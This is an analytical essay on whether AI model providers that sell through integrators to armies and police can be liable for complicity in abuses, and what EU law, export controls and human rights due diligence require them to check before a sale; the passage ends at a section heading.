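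In July 2023 the Ninth Circuit let the main claims against Cisco go ahead. The judges found a substantial effect plausible because the technology was essential to finding the victims and China could not have built it alone at the time. They also found knowledge plausible on the evidence above, and added that the same allegations would probably satisfy a purpose standard, because Cisco had allegedly tailored its product to the campaign to win contracts. The design work in San Jose also mattered because, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Allows Human Rights Claims Against Cisco to Proceed* explained, the Supreme Court had already excluded foreign companies and conduct that took place mostly abroad. This case was among the few kinds that could still proceed.

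The claims rested on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that gives federal courts jurisdiction over civil suits by foreigners for wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". The statute does not list those wrongs. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court had said that judges could, with great caution, recognise a small number of new claims under it.

On June 23, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ended that possibility by six votes to three in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, gave two main reasons. First, such cases nearly always affect foreign policy, because even a suit against an American company requires a court to examine what a foreign government did. Second, the power to create a right to sue belongs to Congress. In *Sosa*, the Court had expected that judges could act in a narrow class of cases without intruding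 on the other branches, but Barrett wrote that this class is "a null set". Since judges cannot create a right to sue for torture, they also cannot create one for aiding it.

One plaintiff, a US citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which covers an individual who "subjects" someone to torture. The majority held that the word does not cover people who only assist, because Congress did not mention aiding and abetting. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan agreed with that result, so only Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have allowed the claim.

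Sotomayor's dissent on the Alien Tort Statute, which Kagan and Jackson joined, accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She pointed out that Cisco had not disputed that international law recognises aiding and abetting, and that China had not objected to the suit, though it had objected to an earlier one. She also cited a count of only 300 suits under the statute up to 2022, of which 52 succeeded. The majority still accepts claims for three offences that the 18th-century jurist William Blackstone described. Sotomayor objected that it never explains why judges may infer those three and no others. Barrett answered that judges in 1789 thought they were finding such claims in existing law, not creating them, and that the Court saw no need to revisit the three. This does not fully answer the objection, because those judges could have found claims for other offences in the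 same way.

The decision is about who may sue in US courts. It does not settle whether Cisco's alleged conduct was complicity under international law, so it does not amount to approval of that conduct. The justices also did not decide whether complicity requires purpose or only knowledge, a question they had left out of their January order accepting the case, *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026).

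Several American claims survive, though most are of limited use to people whom a foreign army or police force has harmed:

- Foreigners can still use the Alien Tort Statute for Blackstone's three offences, which are piracy, violations of safe conduct and offences against ambassadors.
- Torture victims can still sue individuals who tortured them or ordered it, but the 1991 act has never allowed suits against companies.
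- Congress has expressly created aiding-and-abetting claims for acts of international terrorism. These require an attack by an organisation on the government's list of foreign terrorist groups, so they will rarely fit a state end user.
- Victims can try ordinary claims under state law, such as wrongful death, but disputes over time limits and which country's law applies may defeat them.
- Federal prosecutors can still bring charges for war crimes or torture. They are unlikely to do so when the end user is the US military.

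In practice, victims may mostly lose the chance to settle. As the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged, few plaintiffs won a final judgment under the Alien Tort Statute, but many more received large payments out of court.

### Services that anyone can use

The terrorism claims led to a ruling that helps providers of general-purpose products. In January 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, and the Islamic State claimed responsibility. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, failed to remove it, and recommended its posts to interested users.

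In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media platforms had aided an Islamic State attack. The law requires a defendant to have "consciously and culpably" participated in a wrongful act to help it succeed. The platforms had offered the Islamic State the same service as everyone else, their recommendation software treated its posts like any others, and the plaintiffs had shown no particular link between the companies and the attack. Failing to stop a bad user was not enough without an independent duty to act. The justices compared the platforms to phone companies, which do not become accomplices when criminals make calls.

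The justices also treated knowledge and assistance as partly interchangeable. When the help is slight or routine, a plaintiff needs stronger evidence that the defendant meant to take part, and when that evidence is weak, the plaintiff must show more substantial help. The justices accepted that a company could be liable in some cases where it provides routine services in an unusual way or sells dangerous goods. Their example was a drug company that mailed a doctor far more morphine than normal practice would require.

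In 2025 the Court applied the same reasoning to a supply chain. Mexico had sued American gun makers, including Smith & Wesson, for aiding illegal sales to traffickers for Mexican drug cartels. The makers sold to wholesale distributors, which sold to dealers, and only some dealers broke the law. Justice Kagan wrote for a unanimous Court that Mexico had not plausibly alleged more than indifference. Mexico's case was weak partly because the makers did not supply any dealers directly and Mexico had not shown that the distributors lacked independence.

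This case is useful to model providers but does not fit them perfectly. A gun maker does not usually know which dealer will get a particular gun, whereas a provider that licenses its model for one named military platform knows the end user and often helps get the model working on that platform. The more of this work the provider does, the less it resembles Twitter. A provider that offers the same model to every customer of a cloud marketplace is much better protected.

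### The French prosecutions

In Europe, prosecutors and investigating judges have pursued suppliers directly, most prominently in France. Lafarge, a French cement company, kept a plant running in northern Syria during the civil war and paid armed groups, including the Islamic State, partly through intermediaries. In 2021 France's highest court for criminal cases applied a knowledge standard that is demanding for business. It held that a company can be complicit in crimes against humanity if it knows that the principal is committing or about to commit them and that its help makes them easier. The company need not share the principal's aims, and a purely commercial motive is no defence.

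Lafarge was tried for financing terrorism, which is a separate offence from complicity in crimes against humanity. According to Breizh-Info's *Lafarge en Syrie* (2026), the trial of Lafarge and eight other defendants opened in Paris on November 4, 2025. The court had given its judgment by June 2026, when the law firm Gide wrote in *Jugement Lafarge* (2026) that it increased the criminal risk for international groups and their executives, which suggests a conviction. The complicity allegation was not part of this trial, and judges were still investigating it when the trial opened.

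The Amesys case is closer to AI. Amesys sold a mass-surveillance system called Eagle to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya under a 2007 contract. The human rights federation FIDH helped bring the first complaint in October 2011. Its *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya* describes Libyan victims who told French judges how the security services had identified them through surveillance, then arrested and tortured them. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amesys lawsuit re Libya*, Amesys confirms that it had an agreement with Libya but says the equipment could not monitor telephone lines.

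The case has moved very slowly. TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives* recounts that documents from Gaddafi's security services came to light in 2016 and reportedly showed extensive use of the system. Judges made Amesys an "assisted witness" in 2017, a French status for someone under suspicion but not charged. In 2021 they charged the company, two executives and two employees with complicity in torture. The defendants challenged the charges, and an appeals chamber in Paris dealt with that challenge in November 2022. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes the case as ongoing. SecurityWeek reported that judges also charged executives of Nexa, a successor company, over its sale of a system called Cerebro to Egypt.

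Qosmos, another French company, was in the position closest to that of a model provider behind an integrator. Its software, which sorts and identifies internet traffic, was to be one component of a surveillance system that an Italian company, Area, was assembling for the Syrian government. Qosmos said it withdrew in 2011, before the system was running. FIDH and a French partner filed a complaint in 2012, and in 2015 judges made Qosmos an assisted witness. No charges appear to have followed. If the system never worked, prosecutors would have had trouble showing that the software had any effect on a crime, so the case leaves open whether a component supplier can be complicit through an integrator.

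### A model provider behind an integrator

No court is known to have found an AI developer complicit in an international crime, so what follows applies these precedents by analogy. The example is again the interior ministry that used a model to draft an arrest list after a peaceful march.

The detention of 120 marchers is an abuse, but it would probably support an international prosecution only if it was part of more serious abuse. If the ministry tortured the detainees, that would be a principal crime, and the arrests themselves could amount to crimes against humanity if they were part of a widespread or systematic attack on the government's opponents.

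A substantial effect is fairly easy to argue when a model has searched two million posts and produced the names. As with the Golden Shield, the technology helps to find the victims. A substantial effect would be harder to show if the model had only translated posts for other software, or if the ministry already had most of the names from informants. The provider's help still counts even though the integrator helped build the platform, because several people can assist the same crime. The main difficulty is proof, because the ministry and the integrator usually hold the records that link the model to an arrest.

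The mental element is where an intermediary makes the most difference. The evidence in the Cisco case suggests what a prosecutor would look for:

- the integrator's tender documents or demonstrations, if they show the platform picking out protesters
- support requests and training data that reveal what the customer is doing
- exceptions to the usage policy that the provider agreed for this customer
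- warnings from employees, shareholders or outside lawyers, such as the legal warnings sent to Microsoft over its work for the Israeli military
- public reports of torture or unlawful killings by the end user

Public reports alone would probably not be enough in a criminal trial. They show that the ministry tortures people, but the provider must also know that its own help is likely to assist the torture. A single email from the integrator asking for better recognition of protest organisers could be evidence of that knowledge. The ministry need not have told the provider about any particular arrest.

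A model is harder to link to an unlawful strike when the user is an army. A provider may be aware that some unlawful strike will probably happen in a long war, while its model helps with thousands of lawful tasks. The tribunals' "substantial likelihood" test doesn't settle how closely the provider must connect its model with the unlawful strike.

### Does it help not to ask?

Ignorance protected the IG Farben directors, and a provider that has no reason for suspicion is not an accomplice under either standard. But American courts treat a defendant as knowing a fact if he believed it was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, a test the Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A provider that tells its sales staff never to ask which agency is behind an order, because the answer might be awkward, has come close to meeting this test, and the instruction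 would be damaging evidence before a jury.

A provider that never thought to ask how its model would be used is probably not an accomplice, because negligence does not amount to knowledge. The law of complicity therefore gives companies only a weak incentive to investigate, and in some cases rewards them for not investigating.

This leads to an argument, which some company lawyers take seriously, that careful due diligence creates the knowledge that makes a company liable. The Cisco case gives the argument some support, since the plaintiffs used reports by Cisco's own consultants as evidence against it. A provider that commissions a frank study of an interior ministry, files it away and then sells to the ministry anyway has created evidence that a prosecutor can use to show what it knew.

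But the study alone would not make that provider liable, because complicity requires both knowledge and assistance. A provider that learns of a serious risk before the sale can refuse the sale or change it. If it refuses, it has assisted nobody. If it has the integrator remove the search for named people and checks that this works, it has made the crime less likely and has evidence that it was not trying to help. This evidence is especially valuable under a purpose standard or the American requirement of culpable participation. According to the commentary to the UN Guiding Principles, due diligence should help a company show that it took every reasonable step to avoid involvement, but it does not automatically protect the company from liability.

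Avoiding due diligence also does not reliably keep a provider ignorant. Most of the evidence of Cisco's knowledge came from sources that no compliance department could have blocked, including shareholders, newspapers, the State Department and allegedly the customer itself. A provider that does no checks will get much of the same information, but later and without a prepared response.

The concern about complicity is strongest when a provider finds a problem, tries to fix it, fails and keeps supplying the model. Under a knowledge standard, its good intentions are no defence, and its records will show when it learned that the measures were not working. If the provider hosts the model, each further month of service is new assistance given with that knowledge. When a provider has published the model's weights, what it learns after they are downloaded cannot turn the earlier release into knowing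 assistance, although any later support or updates could still count.

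## Which laws make these checks compulsory?

The law of complicity applies once a crime has happened and doesn't require a provider to investigate anyone before a sale. Few laws require this, and the broadest is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. It turns most of the steps in the UN Guiding Principles into legal duties for very large companies, but only from 2029, and it mostly doesn't cover what customers do with a product. The EU's AI Act and export controls fill some of the gaps.

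### The EU due diligence directive

The EU adopted the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024 and cut it back before it applied. According to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026), the member governments adopted the final changes on February 24, 2026, as part of a "simplification" programme. The left-hand column below follows the European Commission's *Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence*, a question-and-answer document on the 2024 version.

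| | 2024 version | After the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion worldwide turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Start | In stages from July 2027 | July 26, 2029 |
| Civil liability | A common EU rule | National law decides |

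A company has to pass the threshold two years in a row to be covered. Member states have until July 26, 2028 to write the rules into national law, and companies must report publicly for financial years starting from January 2030.

For a company based outside the EU, only turnover inside the EU counts, so an American integrator could earn many billions from the US government and still be exempt. A European AI developer that supplies several armies could also be exempt if it has only a few hundred staff. Some licensing businesses have a lower threshold, but only if their agreements ensure a common identity and uniform business methods, which a hotel franchise does but an ordinary model licence does not.

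National supervisory authorities will enforce the duties. They can order a company to change its conduct and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The 2026 changes removed two rules in the 2024 directive that helped victims sue. One made a company liable if it intentionally or negligently failed to prevent or end a harm and so caused or contributed to damage. The other let victims authorise a trade union or a human rights organisation to sue for them. The amended directive doesn't require countries to make companies liable for failing in their due diligence, but if national law does so, victims must be able to get full compensation and have at least five years to sue.

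One surviving rule could help people who lack proof, like the detainees in the arrest-list example. If a claim is plausible, a court must be able to order the company to disclose evidence, including confidential evidence.

### Does the directive cover what customers do?

The directive covers a company's own operations, those of its subsidiaries, and those of business partners in its "chain of activities". On the supply side, the chain includes everything that goes into making a product or providing a service, such as the work of a firm that labels training data. After the sale, it includes only the distribution, transport and storage of a product by partners acting for the company or on its behalf, so it excludes the customer's use of the product.

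The supply half of this definition covers services, but the other half mentions only "a product". FIDH objected during the negotiations that the governments' draft left out both the use of products and services after the sale. Software can presumably be a product when the provider hands over a copy, but access to a hosted model looks more like a service. Coverage could therefore depend on whether a distributor gets a copy of the model or an account, which has little to do with the risk.

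The chain also excludes the distribution, transport and storage of products subject to the EU's dual-use controls or to weapons controls, once the authorities have approved their export. This is presumably because a government has already checked the sale. As worded, the exclusion covers only the activities of business partners, not the exporter's own operations.

Before the amendments, Dunstan Allison-Hope and Jason Pielemeier, two specialists in technology and human rights, called it a misperception that the directive ignores harm from the use of technology (*The Most Important Piece of Tech Regulation You've Never Heard Of*, 2025). The chain of activities limits only what a company must check about its partners. The company's own design, sales and marketing are fully covered, and they argue that harm from use is often linked to those. In its answers, the European Commission similarly told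 companies to identify such harm and change their products or distribution if necessary. BSR, a consultancy on sustainable business, gives the example of selling surveillance software to buyers likely to use it for persecution.

I find this argument persuasive up to a point. The Commission's answers are not law, and they refer to harm "linked to" a company's operations, whereas the directive's phrase, "arising from", is arguably narrower. Allison-Hope and Pielemeier also rely partly on a definition of end users as individuals, which would not cover an army. The University of Oslo's *Sustainability Check* concludes that the directive falls short on surveillance technology because of the limited chain. The 2026 changes did not alter the definition, but the Commission must consider by July 2031 whether to revise it.

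Suppose a provider large enough to be covered licenses a hosted model to a defence integrator, which builds it into an intelligence platform for an army. The integrator is buying a component for its own product, not distributing the model on the provider's behalf, so its work is outside the chain, and the army's air strikes are further outside. That leaves the provider's own decisions, such as signing the contract, tuning the model, or making an exception to its usage policy. If the provider's engineers tune the model to pick out targets, that is clearly one of its own operations, and it would be hard to deny that the foreseeable results arise from it. The case is weaker if the provider only grants a standard licence.

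Even on the broader reading, the provider may not get the information it needs, because business partners don't have to disclose classified information or anything else that would put a state's essential security interests at risk. The directive lists the rights to life, liberty, privacy and freedom of assembly, but its list of treaties omits the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the law of war.

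### France and Germany

France's 2017 duty of vigilance law applies to French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries. They must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm from their own activities, from companies they control, and from subcontractors and suppliers with whom they have an established relationship. The law doesn't list customers, so it would cover an army's use of a model only if a court treated the harm as a result of the provider's own activities. The argument is much the same as under the directive. The French law is stronger in other ways, because a court can order a company to improve its plan and victims can claim damages for harm that a proper plan would have prevented.

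Germany's supply chain act of 2021 covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany and expressly includes services. It defines the supply chain as running from raw materials to delivery to the end customer, so it does not cover how the customer uses the product. The act creates no civil liability of its own. The federal office that enforces it also issues export licences, so the same officials may examine a surveillance company's suppliers under one law and its foreign customers under another. In September 2025 the German government proposed to abolish the reporting duty and limit fines to serious breaches.

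The amended directive lets both countries narrow their laws to match it. It also lets member states adopt more specific rules for particular products, services or situations, so a government could probably still make checks on military AI or surveillance software compulsory. Less relevant law exists outside Europe. *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston, 2025) examined more than a dozen enacted and pending laws and found that many focus on physical goods, and that the United States has no comprehensive due diligence law.

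### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act applies to companies of any size, and whether it covers an AI system depends mainly on what the system is for. The amended Article 2(3), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI systems in so far as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether or not the seller or user is a private company. If an integrator sells one platform to both an army and a police force, the Act still covers the police version, but it would not cover a security service's later use of that version for national security.

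This exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. A provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market therefore keeps its duties for the model even if some of its customers are armies. Under Article 53, it must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

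None of this requires the provider to find out who the end user is. The Act requires providers to give information to integrators, but a provider worried about abuse needs information from integrators. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself focuses relatively little on malicious misuse, while the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for extensive prevention. The code mostly covers very large dangers, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, so it is unlikely to cover a wrongful arrest.

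The Act's strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing and border control. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, these rules apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027. They fall mainly on whoever puts the system on the market under its own name, which is normally the integrator when it builds a police platform on a licensed model.

Article 25 covers companies that change a finished system. Suppose a supplier sells an assistant for searching office documents, and an integrator adapts it to help police assess suspects. The new purpose makes the system high-risk, so the integrator takes on the duties for it, including risk management and arranging human oversight. The original supplier no longer has those duties for the adapted version, but it must cooperate and give the integrator the information it needs. The supplier doesn't have to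 hand over the documentation if it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier can therefore reduce its obligations by adding a sentence to its terms, even if it doesn't try to enforce it.

Article 25 has no effect if the integrator adapts the same assistant exclusively for military use. The Act does not cover the adapted system, so nobody takes on the high-risk duties.

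The Act is also limited to systems that companies supply in the EU or whose output is used there. Its high-risk rules don't apply when a European company sells a platform only to an interior ministry on another continent and the ministry uses the results in its own country.

### Export licences

Export control is the main area where a government may have to approve a sale in advance. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 requires licences for a list of goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, including systems for intercepting phone calls. Article 5 also covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items, which are specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunications systems. An exporter needs a licence for such an item if the authorities tell it that the item may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations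 of human rights or the law of war. An exporter whose own due diligence shows that an item is intended for such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

An exporter that does fewer checks will have less to notify, which is the same weakness as in the law of complicity. In October 2024, the European Commission published step-by-step guidelines for exporters on screening sales. Member states rarely refuse export licences for cyber-surveillance items. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counted 320 applications to export these items in 2024, 233 of them for telecommunications interception systems. Member states issued 293 licences and 13 refusals, compared with 20 refusals the year before. These figures don't include doubtful sales that companies dropped before applying, or exporters that should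 have applied and didn't.

Article 5 is more likely to apply to the integrator's finished platform than to the general-purpose language model inside it, because the model is not specially designed for covert surveillance. Tuning the model to find protest organisers might change that. The regulation can also require a licence for unlisted items meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

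It is unclear what counts as an export when a model is hosted. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE complains in *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025) that the definition is ambiguous for software and technology sent electronically, and that authorities interpret it differently. DIGITALEUROPE has an interest in lighter rules, but the ambiguity also matters for human rights, because a foreign ministry can use a model on a European server without any copy leaving Europe.

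In the United States, the Commerce Department restricts exports of some surveillance equipment and hacking tools, and it can consider human rights when deciding on licences. It can also blacklist foreign companies, as it did in 2021 with the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it announced in May that it was rescinding the rule, days before companies had to comply.

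The State Department published separate guidance in September 2020 for American companies that sell products or services with surveillance capabilities to foreign governments. It applies the UN Guiding Principles to these sales. A seller should consider how the buyer could misuse the product, examine the government's laws and human rights record, write safeguards into the contract and watch for misuse after the sale. The guidance was voluntary, and no later rule appears to have made it compulsory. Like the export rules, it covers foreign customers, so neither applies when an American provider's model reaches the US military or an American immigration agency through an American integrator.

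### Complaints without a court

People who can't sue may still be able to complain to a National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints under the OECD Guidelines. In February 2013, Privacy International and several other groups complained to the British office about Gamma International, whose FinFisher spyware had reportedly been used against Bahraini activists. The office could not establish that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but in its final statement in early 2015 it found that Gamma had not acted consistently with the Guidelines, because the company had no human rights policy and had not shown adequate due diligence. The office recommended that Gamma correct this, but could not fine the company or order compensation.

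This is a useful precedent for secret sales, since the groups partly succeeded without proving who had used the product. It also shows that a successful complaint may achieve little. The American contact point has been weaker still, as it traditionally offers mediation and doesn't rule on whether a company broke the Guidelines. From 2029, the due diligence directive will also let anyone in the EU with objective grounds for concern report a company to supervisory authorities, which can impose fines.

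Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can complain to a data protection authority about misuse of their personal data, and the authority can already stop the processing and impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Authorities have fined both the supplier and an end user of the same facial recognition tool. Sweden's authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview AI's product, and the Dutch authority fined Clearview, an American company, €30.5 million in 2024 for building an illegal database of faces.

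The GDPR is harder to apply to a model provider than to Clearview, which collected the photographs itself. A provider that only handles data on a customer's instructions is usually a "processor", with fewer duties than the customer. The GDPR also doesn't cover member states' own national security activities, although a company in Europe that processes data for a foreign army can't rely on that exclusion so easily. In December 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties tested this by complaining to Ireland's data protection authority about Microsoft's processing of data for the Israeli military.

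### Who falls outside every regime?

The table shows how the AI Act and export controls apply to four possible sales. From 2029, the due diligence directive could add duties in each case, but only if the provider exceeds the directive's thresholds, and those duties would mainly cover the provider's own operations.

| Sale through an integrator | AI Act | Export control |
|---|---|---|
| American provider to the US military | Model duties only, if the provider also sells the model in the EU | None |
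| EU provider to its own country's army | Model duties only | None |
| EU provider to police in another EU country | Model duties, plus high-risk rules for many police uses from December 2027 | Normally none |
| EU provider to police outside the EU | Model duties only, if the provider also sells the model in the EU | Possible licence for the platform |

If a European company below the directive's thresholds builds a system exclusively for its own country's army, none of these laws requires the company to ask how the army will use it. An American integrator that sells only to American agencies has no such duty either. A provider that publishes its model weights has no buyer to check, and export rules generally exempt software that is freely available to the public.

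There are serious arguments for exempting defence. *Recital 24*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, officially justifies the AI Act's exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties make member states responsible for national security and that international law is the framework for military activity. Armies may also lawfully do things in war that would be abuses in peacetime, so rules written for recruitment software or exam grading don't suit them well. Governments add that public documentation could help an enemy and that slow approvals could leave their forces behind those of a less careful rival.

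The main argument against the AI Act's exemption is that excluding military systems removes one set of duties from software suppliers without replacing it. The law of war binds states and individual fighters, but it does not require a supplier to investigate its customers. The exemption also depends on purpose, so a government could bring a surveillance platform under it by moving the platform from its police to its security service, even if the software and the people monitored stayed the same.

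The case for exempting defence is reasonably good for the army's own operations, but much weaker for the checks a private company could make before it sells. Secrecy doesn't justify exempting the supplier too, because the due diligence directive already protects classified information separately, and a provider can decide not to tune a model for targeting without seeing any secrets.

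## What should a provider check before it sells to an integrator?

Few laws require a provider to investigate an integrator's customers, so providers mostly choose for themselves what to check before a sale. The UN Guiding Principles and the OECD's AI guidance give advice, but neither has a ready-made procedure for military or police customers. In a hypothetical sale, an integrator wants to license a general language model for an intelligence platform used by both a border police force and an army. The platform translates documents, matches people against watchlists and suggests targets for air strikes, a task armies call target nomination.

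### Which sales need a full review?

The OECD suggests an escalation system, in which a short questionnaire is used to identify risky cases and staff investigate those further before anyone approves the sale. A company can build this on the checks it may already run for export controls and sanctions, known as "know your customer" checks, to establish who a buyer is and what it does.

An integrator may be a respectable software company with no complaints against it, and so easily pass a questionnaire that covers only the buyer. The provider therefore needs to ask who the integrator's own customers are. It should carry out a full review if they include any army, police force, intelligence service or border agency, if the model is to be used in a country at war, or if the integrator asks to tune the model or relax the usage policy.

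Sales staff often learn these things first, but they have little reason to mention them if their pay depends on closing the deal. The OECD recommends training staff on how customers might misuse the product and making responsible conduct part of their performance incentives. For sales partners, which include integrators, it recommends the same measures plus contract requirements and a channel for reporting risks.

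Shift, a non-profit that specialises in the UN Guiding Principles, describes a precedent from medical equipment in its guide *Business Model Red Flags*. GE discovered that some clinics in India were using its portable ultrasound machines to identify female fetuses for abortion, which Indian law forbids. GE improved the training of its sales agents and put warnings in its sales contracts and on the machines. Shift does not assess how well this worked. Training an AI integrator would have to go further, because an integrator changes the product as well as selling it. Its engineers need to know both which buyers to avoid and which tasks the model does badly.

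### What should the provider find out about the deal?

The provider should start by asking the integrator for a list of end users. If their names are secret, the integrator can usually still give the country, the type of agency and the branch. The branch matters because one branch of an agency may investigate drug smuggling while another deports families. The provider should also ask whether allied forces can log in, and whether the licence covers customers the integrator finds later, since the provider would then be approving sales without knowing who the buyers are.

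The provider should next find out what the platform does. Brochures are a poor guide, since Shift warns that products described as "situational awareness", "object recognition" or "decision support" may end up supporting targeting. A demonstration with made-up data is better, especially if the integrator follows one case from beginning to end. In the invented platform, the model might translate an intercepted message, match a name in it to a watchlist, and then put that person's location on an army officer's screen as a possible target. The OECD points out that two AI systems can each be harmless alone but become harmful when they interact, which a provider would miss if it assessed only the translation feature.

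The provider can research the end users' records through court judgments, UN investigations, reports by human rights groups and databases of AI incidents. It should look mainly for the kind of abuse that the platform would make easier. For watchlist matching, a history of wrongly detaining people because of their names is more relevant than a history of corrupt purchasing. Finding no reports of abuse is much less reassuring in a country that jails reporters than in one with a free press.

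Besides checking whether the sale needs a licence, the provider should find out whether the police need a warrant to search phone records, whether detainees see a judge, and whether anyone outside the agency can inspect how it uses the platform. If local law conflicts with international standards, the OECD advises companies to state their human rights commitments and negotiate over them before deployment.

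The provider also needs to know who can switch off the integrator's safeguards, who reads the usage logs, and what recourse a wrongly matched traveller has. A safeguard built into the software, such as requiring a second officer to confirm each match, is generally worth more than a promise. Contract terms can help too, but may not bind an end user that never signed them.

### What does armed conflict add?

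Companies whose business touches an armed conflict should carry out heightened due diligence, which considers how a product could affect the conflict itself as well as the harm to people's rights that an ordinary review covers. A company that supplies one side is not neutral, even if it has no opinion about the war. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, explained the idea in a 2020 report and published a practical guide with the UN Development Programme in 2022.

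This requires a conflict analysis that identifies who is fighting and over what, which groups have suffered, what could make the violence worse, and who would gain from the product. In the invented sale, the provider might learn that the army is fighting separatists in the border region and that most people on the police watchlist belong to the separatists' ethnic group. One side could then use watchlist matching to control the movements of a whole population, a risk that error rates don't measure.

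Whether a provider needs to do heightened due diligence depends on where the end user operates, not where the provider is based. An American provider selling to an American integrator is still linked to a conflict abroad if the integrator's platform helps choose targets there. The provider may also need to start heightened due diligence before fighting begins. Warning signs include emergency laws, a build-up of weapons and increasingly hostile speech about a particular group.

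The provider also has to understand international humanitarian law well enough to ask sensible questions about it. Three rules matter most for target nomination:

- **Distinction.** Armies may aim attacks only at fighters and military objects. The provider should ask what evidence the platform treats as a sign that someone is a fighter.
- **Proportionality.** An army may not attack if it expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The provider should ask whether anyone estimates how many civilians are near the target, and how.
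- **Precautions.** Attackers must do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians. The provider should ask who checks each nomination and how much time they have.

The provider can partly answer the last question by calculating how much time officers have to review each target. Four officers who each work eight hours a day have 1,920 minutes between them. That allows about 19 minutes per target if the platform nominates 100 a day, but less than two if it nominates 1,000. Shift warns more generally that decision-support systems can compress human judgement while increasing the speed and scale of attacks. An army can therefore truthfully tell the provider that a human approves every target, even when that person has too little time to check them.

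Shift also recommends asking about battle testing and about diversion, where a weapon reaches people who were never meant to have it. For software, diversion could be as simple as sharing a login with an allied militia.

### Ranking the risks

A review like this will find more problems than the provider can deal with at once. Under the standards, the provider should rank them by severity and likelihood. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (how far it cannot be put right). The three functions of the hypothetical platform rank very differently.

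| | Document translation | Watchlist matching | Target nomination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Usually minor, but serious if an officer acts on a mistake | Detention or deportation | Death or serious injury |
| Scope | Everyone whose documents the agencies translate | Potentially every traveller | The person nominated and anyone nearby |
| Irremediability | Low, if someone can recheck the original | Mixed: an agency can release and compensate a detainee, but may be unable to bring back someone it has deported | Complete, if someone dies |
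| Likelihood | Frequent errors, few of them harmful | Almost certain for some travellers | Depends on the army's checks and record |

False matches are almost certain because so few travellers are on the watchlist. Suppose a million people cross the border in a month, 100 of them are on the list, and the platform correctly flags 95. If it also wrongly flags only one in every thousand of the others, it will produce about 1,000 false matches, and more than 90% of the people it flags will be the wrong people.

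Target nomination might produce far fewer errors than translation, but it should still rank first. Under Principle 24 of the UN Guiding Principles, companies should first address the most severe harms and those that could not be remedied if action were delayed. The OECD is a little more flexible. If one risk is severe but unlikely and another is mild but likely, it expects a company to monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it considers most significant at the time. It also expects the company to be able to defend its ranking, which would be hard for a provider that put translation first because translation errors are the most common.

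Translation can be dangerous even when it ranks last. In 2017, Israeli police detained a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his Arabic caption, "good morning", as "attack them". They released him within hours, so the harm was limited, but an army that used the same translation to choose a target could not have undone its mistake. If a military uses translations to help nominate targets, the provider should rank that use as high as targeting itself.

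### What can tests of the model show?

A provider can test its own model without anyone's permission, so it may be tempted to do that instead of asking awkward questions about its customers. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) shows the uses and limits of such tests. The researchers turned the criteria in the UN Guiding Principles into measurements and tried them on five language models, since replaced by newer ones. The models wrote headlines for 14 news articles about Donald Trump's false claim that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating people's pets.

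Llama 4 Maverick performed worst, failing to correct the claim in 24.8% of its headlines, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 performed best, failing in 13.8%. But when Claude failed, it was the most likely of the models to mention the ethnicity of the people involved, doing so in 72.8% of those headlines, which a simple accuracy score would not have shown.

The researchers left irremediability out of their measurements because it depends on the organisation using the model, not on the output. They also warn that their results do not transfer easily to other fields, since the same error can be trivial in one story and dangerous in another.

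For the invented platform, the provider could use made-up names and documents to test whether the model confuses Arabic names more often than Spanish ones, or whether it flags uncertainty about slang. Bad enough results could justify refusing a sale, but the tests alone can't justify making one, because the provider still wouldn't know who is on the watchlist, what an officer does after a match, or whether a traveller can appeal. If the border police keep a list of journalists to arrest, a model that never makes a mistake will even do more harm than one that often does.

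### Can the provider rely on the integrator's checks?

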